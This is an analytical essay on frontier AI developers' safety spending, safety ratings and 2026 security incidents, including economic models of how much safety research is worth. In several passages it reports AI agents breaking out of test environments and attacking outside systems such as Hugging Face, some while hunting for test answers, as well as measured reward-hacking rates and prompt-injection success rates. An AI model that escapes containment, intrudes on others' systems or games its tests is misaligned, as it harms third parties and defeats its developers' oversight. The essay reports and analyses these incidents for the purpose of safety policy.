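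Headcount is also a poor guide to results. The columnist notes that about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the protein-folding work that won its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize. A small safety team could be similarly productive, but it could also be too small to check everything that thousands of colleagues build.

### Computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three regular measures of AI development, including how a developer divides its computing power. In the one sample week it covers, about 6 per cent of research computing went to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share was 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself.

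Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July and gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of safety work. Where work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it calls the figures conservative. If, for example, another 6 per cent of research computing served both aims, counting half as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 9 per cent.

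A single week may be unrepresentative, since a large training run could lower the share and pre-release testing could raise it. Anthropic also chose the week and classified the work itself. The week fell just before the company discovered intrusions by its own agents and well before it transferred staff in the autumn, so the share may be higher now.

OpenAI has not published a comparable share. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for inference (running trained models), but only for the inference it covers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 5 per cent to the total.

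In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Some of the work on other models may have concerned safety, but restricting one model does not turn all its computing power over to safety research.

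#### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In 2023 OpenAI promised a new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to align AI much more intelligent than people. Within a year both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. Fortune's sources said the company repeatedly declined the team's requests for computing power. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team, but other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said it had to hold back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

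This account comes largely from unnamed sources and a departing leader, and McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune. Still, it is unusually direct evidence of how a developer chose between safety and other uses of its computing power. The researchers had projects ready, but the company decided that other uses were worth more.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a fifth of everything OpenAI would later buy. If a company's computing power doubles every year, 20 per cent of its first-year total is only 2.5 per cent of its fourth-year total. Promising 20 per cent of current computing power each year would be a much larger commitment.

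### Money

Anthropic's draft prospectus left out its spending on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the published accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 38 per cent of the company's computing bill in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest covers research, training, internal use and free users, but the accounts do not show how much of it was for safety.

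Combining the accounts with the sample week gives a rough estimate. If 6 per cent of the $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and internal use went to safety, it spent about $350 million on computing for safety in the first half of 2026, or $700 million at an annual rate. The six-month figure would be about 4 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill and 2 per cent of its revenue for the period.

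This estimate leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research. It probably leaves out much of Anthropic's security spending too. By the end of November, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own. This work protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so an accountant could reasonably classify it as safety, ordinary security or part of the cost of building models.

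### Why the figures are hard to compare

The published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | Employees at four developers, March 2026 | Glass.ai relied on public profiles, and the companies dispute the count |
| 6% | Anthropic's computing for AI research, one week in July 2026 | Anthropic did its own classification and counted work with equal benefits as capability work |
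| About 20% | The OpenAI inference that the company monitors, August 2026 | OpenAI did not disclose how much it monitors |
| 20% | The computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, spread over four years | OpenAI reportedly never provided it |

Some safety work, such as writing procedures or investigating incidents, needs many people and little computing power, while monitoring agents needs few people and a lot of computing power. A developer with 3 per cent of its staff and 15 per cent of its computing power on safety could therefore care about it as much as a developer with those shares reversed.

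Much safety work also improves the product. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably reduces some dangers and pleases customers. A test for deception may reveal ordinary mistakes that the developer would want to fix anyway. A company that counts all such work can report a large safety budget without giving up any profit, while one that counts only work with no commercial use will report a very small budget.

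The overlap makes it harder to judge a company's motives, but it doesn't make the work less useful. A dollar spent on reliability may prevent an accident even if the developer spent it to win a contract. Developers are most likely to neglect work that mainly protects people who are not their customers, as argued in the first section. The shares published so far don't separate this work from the rest.

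Safety research can also advance capabilities. A method for supervising a powerful model may let a developer train a more powerful one. In that case, the computing power used for the research provides some safety but also creates some additional danger, and the net effect depends on how the developer uses the method.

Safety spending also doesn't always appear as a separate project. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes isolating models on virtual machines, cutting whole clusters off from the internet and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These measures make ordinary research slower and more expensive. A developer that builds them in from the start may spend less on identifiable safety projects than one that has to add them later, and still be safer.

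### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, a measure economists use for how much people value avoiding small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over two decades, avoiding it would justify spending about 5 per cent of national income each year, even if nobody cared about future generations. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the country in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's income to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

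As Jones points out, this calculation leaves out whether the spending would work. Someone may be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk, but should not pay it for a project that has no effect. He therefore builds a model in which a country spends a share s of its income on reducing the risk every year for T years. Its formula for the remaining risk can be written as

δ = δ₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·(1 − ξ)^(sT)]

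Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the part of that risk that spending could ever remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of this removable risk that spending a year's income would eliminate.

In the main case, the initial risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the removable part. T is ten years, so spending a tenth of national income each year would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Jones values the life people would have left after those ten years at about 120 times a year's consumption. Each additional dollar spent is a greater sacrifice because people have less left to consume.

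An approximation in Jones's slides suggests spending 40 per cent of national income in this case. Solving the equation exactly gives about 16 per cent, and spending that much would lower the risk to about 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the exact answer changes with effectiveness when the other numbers stay the same.

| Removable risk that a year's income would eliminate | Best annual spending, as a share of income |
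|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 20% | About 7% |
| 50% | About 16% |
| 90% | About 10% |

As safety research becomes more effective, the best amount to spend on it rises at first, because each dollar achieves more. It later falls, because a very effective programme soon removes most of the risk it can. The effectiveness of safety research therefore does not by itself justify the largest budget.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, was between 0 and 2 per cent, and the effectiveness ξ between 0 and 99 per cent. The best spending level averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations, but zero in 33 per cent, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. If people also put some value on a future population the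 same size as today's, the average rises to 18.4 per cent and the share of simulations where the best level is zero falls to 15 per cent.

Jones concludes that spending a third of 1 per cent of national income on safety, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. The rough estimate of Anthropic's safety computing is less than a hundredth of that. If four developers each spent $1 billion a year on safety computing and another $1 billion on staff, their total of $8 billion would be only about a twelfth of Jones's figure. These spending levels are invented and perhaps generous.

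The comparison is not quite fair to developers. The $100 billion is for a whole country and could pay for government work or defences against engineered viruses, so a developer that spends far less is not necessarily responsible for the entire gap. Jones also asks whether slowing AI development might reduce the risk effectively, and whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

The simulations that put optimal spending at zero may also underestimate it. Jones assumes that each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. In practice, the first few billion dollars might remove a larger fraction because they could pay for unusually cheap precautions, such as repairing a known weakness in containment. Optimal spending in the model could then be zero even when a modest amount would be well worthwhile.

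*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion with less support. It estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using a low risk estimate attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and it calls the present underinvestment "colossal". But it compares a risky future with one in which spending has made success certain. The estimate therefore measures the value of eliminating the risk and doesn't show how much another dollar of spending would reduce it.

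### Who should give up the computing power?

Gan's paper on computing power considers a narrower problem, in which a regulator wants a single developer to do more safety research during the dangerous stage of development that Gan studied in his paper on the race. The developer can take the computing power for this research from serving customers or from its work on more capable models. Gan asks which option would lower the risk more for each unit of service that customers lose.

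The starting point is the same as in the race, with 5 per cent of computing power for safety research and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Half of what the developer learns about safety comes without any dedicated computing, for example from studying models in use. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share. If that share is s, the speed of learning compared with full speed is

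½ + ½·√(s/5%)

Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. But what the developer learns reduces every later danger, so learning early has large benefits.

In the main comparison, customers may lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the stage, or about 2.1 months' worth. The table shows some ways to use that allowance.

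| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers give up more, but only early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Research gives up a constant share (if customers can never use more than 45%) | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

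Moving safety research to the start works better than spreading it evenly. Early research protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less because there is less computing power at that stage and the models are weaker. In the best such plan that Gan tested, more than a third of the computing power goes to safety at the start, and the risk falls to 51 per cent. This plan does not delay the more capable models.

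Slower capability research, like delay in the race model, allows more time to learn about safety but prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so taking computing power from research reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers.

However, slower research also harms customers, because better models reach them later. When the dangerous stage ends, capability research no longer needs its computing power. If customers can then use all of it, they lose a lot by waiting, and their loss is 68 per cent larger when computing power is taken from research than when it is taken directly from them. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the machines suit only training, their loss is about 6 per cent smaller when it is taken from research. The two methods are equally good if customers would receive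 63.5 per cent of research's computing power when the stage ends. Above that share, it is better to take computing power from customers than from research.

In Gan's analysis, whether extra safety computing should come from capability research depends on how much computing that research uses. If capability research at full speed takes more than 64 per cent of a developer's computing power, it should give some up regardless of how much customers could use later, because a small cut then delays progress very little. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing in early 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should take extra safety computing from capability research. But that 73 per cent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below the threshold. The corresponding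 figure for 2025 was at least 62 per cent, just under the threshold.

The case for cutting research also grows stronger as customers give up more computing power, because they miss each further unit more. Once the allowance exceeds about 30 per cent of their services during the stage, taking it from research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could eventually use everything the research releases.

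#### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan assumed that safety research is very effective, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If the research were only a tenth as productive, taking computing power from customers would reduce the hazard more than taking it from capability research, because slower capability progress would mostly prolong exposure.

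How much customers and research should each contribute also depends on how quickly extra AI service loses value. Gan assumes that four times as much service is worth twice as much to customers. If the value of extra service falls faster than that, customers can give up less without much harm, and research should contribute more. The initial risk hardly affects this choice. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best customer-funded plan lowers it to 14 per cent, and when the risk is 5 per cent, the best plan lowers it to 2.6 per cent.

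The overlap between safety and capability research also affects how well a regulator can plan. Gan considers a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research does not advance capabilities, the best fixed rule comes within about 0.3 percentage points of what a well-informed regulator could achieve with similarly simple rules. If it does, the rule can fall short by 5.9 points when customers can use all the released computing power. The regulator could then have required more safety research, since it would also have brought customers better models sooner.

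Gan takes the size of customers' sacrifice as given, but Jones's value of life allows a rough check on it. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, the best customer-funded plan lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points, which is worth about $240,000 a person. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 2.1 months of service brings in about $12 billion. If customers lose another $3 of benefit for each dollar of revenue, the total cost is about $47 billion, or $140 for each American. On these numbers, the extra safety research would be worth doing even if it were far less effective than Gan assumes.

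More safety research might even be in the developer's own interest. Reducing the chance of losing a $1.3 trillion company by 2.4 percentage points is worth about $31 billion to its owners, more than twice the lost revenue. Managers who believed these numbers would fund more safety research even if they cared nothing for the public. Those who don't fund more may think that the danger is smaller or the research less useful. They may also fear that customers they turn away will go to a rival and stay there, a loss that the single developer in Gan's model doesn't face.

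### A low share or too little?

The shares of staff and computing power devoted to safety are low, but that alone does not show that developers invest too little. A developer might use 6 per cent of its research computing for safety because no further safety work would help, while another might use 30 per cent and still neglect a precaution that would prevent a disaster. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for developers to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below that, but the proposal is a judgement about priorities and does not measure what the money would achieve.

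Evidence about projects that developers turned down or postponed is more useful. OpenAI's refusals in 2023 and 2024 show that its safety researchers could have used more computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of some "Moonshot R&D" projects from mid-May to the end of September to concentrate its resources on another safety goal that it expected to bring larger benefits. This is a sensible way to manage a limited budget, but it also suggests that the company had more worthwhile safety work than it was prepared to fund or staff at the time.

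Anthropic's 18,000 security issues are also evidence of underinvestment, since the company was still finding weaknesses to repair as it put in more effort. But Amodei describes the number as typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. Some of the work may have become possible only recently, and if so, Anthropic was not wrong to spend less on it before. Many of the issues may also have been minor.

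If Anthropic needed well over 100 more people on safety in November, it may have had too few in March. Or the right number may have risen as its models became more capable and AI attacks more common. In either case, managers thought the employees they transferred in the autumn would do more good in safety than in their old jobs, so the earlier division of staff was no longer the best one by the company's own standards.

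One reply is that developers could not spend much more on safety effectively. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, new ones need supervision, and nobody knows how to solve some of the most important problems. A company that tripled its safety budget in a month might mostly pay more for the same people. Gan's square-root formula partly accounts for these limits, since four times as much safety computing speeds up learning by only half.

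The transfers weaken this reply because they show that engineers who train models can also work on safety. AI may ease the shortage further. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents carried out a safety research project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of computing power and closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a week.

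That is about $22 an hour for each agent, so $350 million would pay for more than 19,000 such projects. But the agents worked on a problem with a measurable score, and many questions about whether a model can be trusted don't have one. Developers would soon run out of suitable problems, or of people able to check the answers. A misaligned AI might also produce safety research that looks better than it is.

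The reply is weakest for monitoring and containment, where developers can usefully spend more without any scientific breakthrough. OpenAI had the staff and knowledge to monitor far more of its agents' work before July 2026, and extended the monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion. Before then, it had apparently decided that the additional protection was not worth the extra 20 per cent of computing power.

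## Do developers' safety practices match their promises?

Budgets show only how much a developer spends on safety. To find out whether developers keep their promises, outsiders have graded companies on what they publish and tested their models. The security incidents of 2026 provided another kind of evidence by exposing work that developers normally keep private.

### How outsiders grade developers

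For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered the evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey of the companies. The experts gave grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero) in the areas they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores.

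In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9. The institute gave failing grades to xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33). The scores are a better guide than the letter grades, since the institute's report gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another.

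Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information and a B for governance, but only a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans to control AI that is at least as capable as people. No company scored higher in that category. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for this, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

The index measures openness as well as safety. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it did not try to judge how much they invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition whose survey it did not answer, so missing information may explain some of the fall. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs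 in use.

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral observer either. It writes in a two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also chose the panel, which includes well-known critics of the industry such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, a position the institute promotes. With equal weights, that indicator would make up less than 2 per cent of the total. The institute's views have probably lowered all the grades more than they have changed the companies' ranking.

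SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' documented risk management. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work at SaferAI, later assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible.

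A company can score well with SaferAI by making firm commitments, whether or not it keeps them. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored poorly despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's stated aim of improving risk management and making companies more accountable. Given that aim, SaferAI is likely to treat a vague policy as a fault even where a developer has good reasons to want discretion. SaferAI's results also don't independently confirm the index, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks.

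*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company from what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately gave all 480 answers and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30, and Apple lowest, with four.

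A "no" in this study may only mean that a company kept its practices private, since just one of the eight commitments required public reports. Some "yes" scores may also be too generous, because companies whose models don't produce sound or images automatically passed the watermarking questions. The researchers want companies to publish proof that they keep their commitments, and their method favours companies that publish a lot.

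| | White House commitments met by the end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Risk management, 2025 (SaferAI) | Safety index, July 2026, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 18% | 0.65 |

The order is much the same in each column. The levels are not comparable, so the table does not show that practice got worse between 2024 and 2026.

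### Which promises companies kept

In the White House study, the answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market clearly encourages. At most three had a visible programme for detecting threats from insiders. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the government examine their models. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources. OpenAI failed that question despite its high total, which is consistent with reports that it refused to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

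This is roughly what the gap between private and social returns predicts, because the most popular commitment was also good advertising. But companies have a strong private reason to protect their model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing for it. (The study gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent. The second figure can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no full marks the average could not exceed 21 per cent.)

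Secrecy probably explains much of this result, since describing defences can help attackers. Some of the 11 also had few weights to protect. Salesforce, for example, mostly builds on other companies' models, and Meta was giving its main models away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each got two thirds of the marks by describing some of their precautions, so companies can apparently disclose more than most did.

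### Testing and safety reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient.

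Automation helps, but it would have to speed up testing a great deal to make a week-long test worthwhile. Suppose that testers find half of an AI model's dangerous abilities in two months and keep finding the rest at the same proportional rate. A week of testing would then reveal about 8 per cent of them, or about a third if automation made testing five times as fast. In Choi and colleagues' model, a test that catches so small a share is not worth waiting for.

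Other developers released models before publishing their safety results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, rather thin safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google regarded the March version as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report in August. Both companies had signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 to assess and manage severe risks.

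Even a three-week delay matters, because writing up finished tests costs very little compared with training a model. A missing report therefore suggests either that the tests were unfinished or that nobody with the power to hold the release insisted on having the report first. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, though one would be more worrying than the other.

Companies also became less open about their models in general. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle, and xAI scored 14. The 2025 index added several companies and asked for information that is harder to find, such as how people use the models, so the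 drop in the average exaggerates the change, but it is still large enough to matter.

#### Has practice improved in 2026?

Developers now publish more, and more regularly. All five American developers in the table had published and updated safety frameworks by June 2026, and Meta was doing more internal and external testing than before. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that the major developers now routinely have outsiders test their models before release. thezvi also values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, which often contain embarrassing details that a report written to please a marketing department would leave out.

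The independence of testing has improved less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, criticized a persistent gap between companies' frameworks and their practice, and listed independent oversight among the basic requirements they failed to meet. The July 2026 edition made much the same criticism. Almost no company had outsiders review its own safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the outside groups that tested their models. A paid tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, though payment does not necessarily bias the results.

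No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people do harm by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. xAI had published no results on whether its models could automate AI research.

OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing that ends before release can still protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during that earlier internal use. About a month after the institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, so the other companies' practices may have been no better.

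In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Thezvi judges that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality". The companies have partly kept it, letting evaluators in but withholding some access to protect trade secrets.

### Escapes from test environments

OpenAI's models attacked outsiders during tests, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. Anthropic's first three went back to April, and it disclosed a fourth in September.

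Anthropic and Meta both blamed mistakes in setting up the tests. Such mistakes look cheap to prevent, and preventing them doesn't require a new theory of alignment. Keeping test systems apart from live ones is ordinary practice in computer security, and engineers can check that a system is isolated before they put a model into it.

Looking for past intrusions apparently took little effort too. Anthropic reviewed its test runs, found the first three intrusions and published the results nine days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic could presumably have run a similar review in May or June, although OpenAI's announcement gave it a better idea of what to look for. An occasional spot check would not have been enough. If each of the three intrusions happened in a single run, reading a random 1 per cent of the runs would have given only a 3 per cent chance of seeing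 any of them.

An invented example shows why a company might still neglect a cheap precaution. Suppose that checking every test environment costs $200,000 a year and removes a 4 per cent chance of an intrusion. An intrusion would cost outsiders $10 million, and it would cost the developer $20 million only if it became public. The checks would save outsiders an average of $400,000, so they are worth doing for society even if they save the developer nothing. If every intrusion became public, the checks would save the developer an average of $800,000, and it would pay for them out of self-interest. If only one in ten did, they would save it $80,000, which is less than they cost, so a selfish company would not pay for them.

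Failing to take a cheap precaution is stronger evidence of underinvestment than failing to solve a difficult problem. But it does not show whether managers ignored outsiders' losses or made a mistake. The events of July suggest at least some error, since the developers later spent heavily on work that would have been cheaper to do beforehand, and have also faced the lawsuits and delays.

In developers' defence, any precaution looks obvious after the accident it would have prevented, and they have to guard against hundreds of possible mistakes without knowing which one will matter. Even so, money was hardly the obstacle. At the price in the example, 100 precautions would cost $20 million a year, a tiny part of what Anthropic spends on computing. The obstacle may well have been a shortage of attention from the engineers who run the tests, because competition to release the next model takes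 up a lot of it.

Ensuring that a model won't break into a stranger's computer just because it can is much harder than setting up test environments correctly, and nobody knows how to guarantee it. The incidents are weak evidence that developers underinvest in this problem, because more money might not have solved it in time. But a developer that cannot trust its models has more reason to take cheap precautions, such as checking that its test environments are set up correctly.

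Slow disclosure made matters worse. Google did not disclose its model's May intrusions until September, and it is unclear when Google found out about them. If it knew in May, it could have said so then, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have checked their own tests before July.

In early September, Anthropic described its response to its own security incidents. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that the company also introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data. Customers had complained about how long Anthropic kept their data, so the new system may win sales as well as prevent harm, whereas better isolation of internal tests does not win sales.

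### Anthropic's 18,000 security issues

Anthropic found and fixed 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That could be a sign of past neglect or of unusual diligence, and the company has published too little about the issues to tell which.

Searches elsewhere support Amodei's claim that such numbers are typical. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities*, about 50 organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had each found hundreds of serious software flaws within two months. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different* suggests that some companies have found many more than 18,000, but names none.

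Most of the 18,000 issues in Anthropic's own systems were probably minor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, it found 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 as serious. Anthropic and six outside firms then checked 1,752 of those. About 90 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as Anthropic had thought. If the 62 per cent rate holds for all 6,202, about 17 per cent of the issues in the scan were serious, compared with 20 per cent at Cloudflare. If the share in Anthropic's own systems was similar, between 3,000 and 3,600 of the 18,000 issues were serious.

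That is still a lot for a company that had promised to protect its model weights, and it shows how little published policies reveal. Anthropic had one of the best scores for weight security in the White House study, but the researchers could see only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Some of the 18,000 issues probably existed by then, though many must be newer because Anthropic has grown so fast.

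Judging whether Anthropic had neglected its security requires knowing how long the serious flaws had existed and whether an ordinary audit in 2025 could have found them. If an audit could have found them, the company should have looked harder; otherwise, it deserves credit for using its best tools on its own systems. It would also help to know how many known flaws remain, since Anthropic announced only those it had already fixed.

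Repairs to other people's software have gone more slowly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) separately reports that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed repairs to 629 of them, or 12 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of these flaws were new and some repairs may have gone unreported. But the incentives also differ. Anthropic gains directly from repairing its own systems and can pay for the work. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and most of the benefit of their work goes to strangers.

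### How much is choice and how much is the market?

The leading American developers compete for many of the same customers, engineers and chips, so competition alone would make them about equally careful. Their scores on the safety index range from 0.65 to 2.66, which suggests that other factors also affect how careful they are.

The scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall comes from developers' choices and how much from the market. The five American developers average 1.78, while an A is worth 4.0, so the average shortfall is about 2.2 points. If all five matched Anthropic, the highest scorer, the shortfall would fall by about 0.9 points, or 40 per cent. Anthropic has succeeded in this market with that score, so a company can do at least that well and still compete. The other 60 per cent would remain, and may come from competition, from problems nobody can yet solve, or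 from standards that only the reviewers hold.

Letter grades are imprecise, and developers' choices do not account for all of the 40 per cent. Developers also differ in what they sell and how much the law already requires of them. The highest-scoring companies also tend to have the strongest models, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team with a longer lead can be safer and still win. Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses, which may care more about reliability than people who use a chatbot for fun do.

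Still, the differences between Meta and xAI are hard to explain by the market. Neither leads the field, yet Meta's score is twice xAI's. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in half a year while xAI fell. The change in rank is partly due to xAI not answering the survey, but that was also a choice, and answering takes little effort.

The five developers differ most in the areas where good practice costs fairly little. Their grades for governance, which includes protection for whistleblowers, range from B to F, while their grades for plans to control very capable AI range only from D+ to F. Competition and the difficulty of the work seem to hold all of them back on the expensive problems, but managers can choose whether to adopt the less expensive practices.

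iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes test results published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

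These differences are too large for the market to explain. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face while looking for test answers, so the company had a particular reason to work on this fault. Google did better on a different problem. Its Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them only 2.3 to 2.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to a cheaper line, so comparing it with OpenAI's flagship probably makes Google look worse than it is.

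Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia. It does not seem to have favoured Nvidia, since an Nvidia model was the easiest to attack with prompt injection, at 94.3 per cent. The researchers also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Customers whose AI agents obey an attacker will complain to the developer or leave, but the victims of a biological attack may never have been customers, so they may not have the same influence on the developer.

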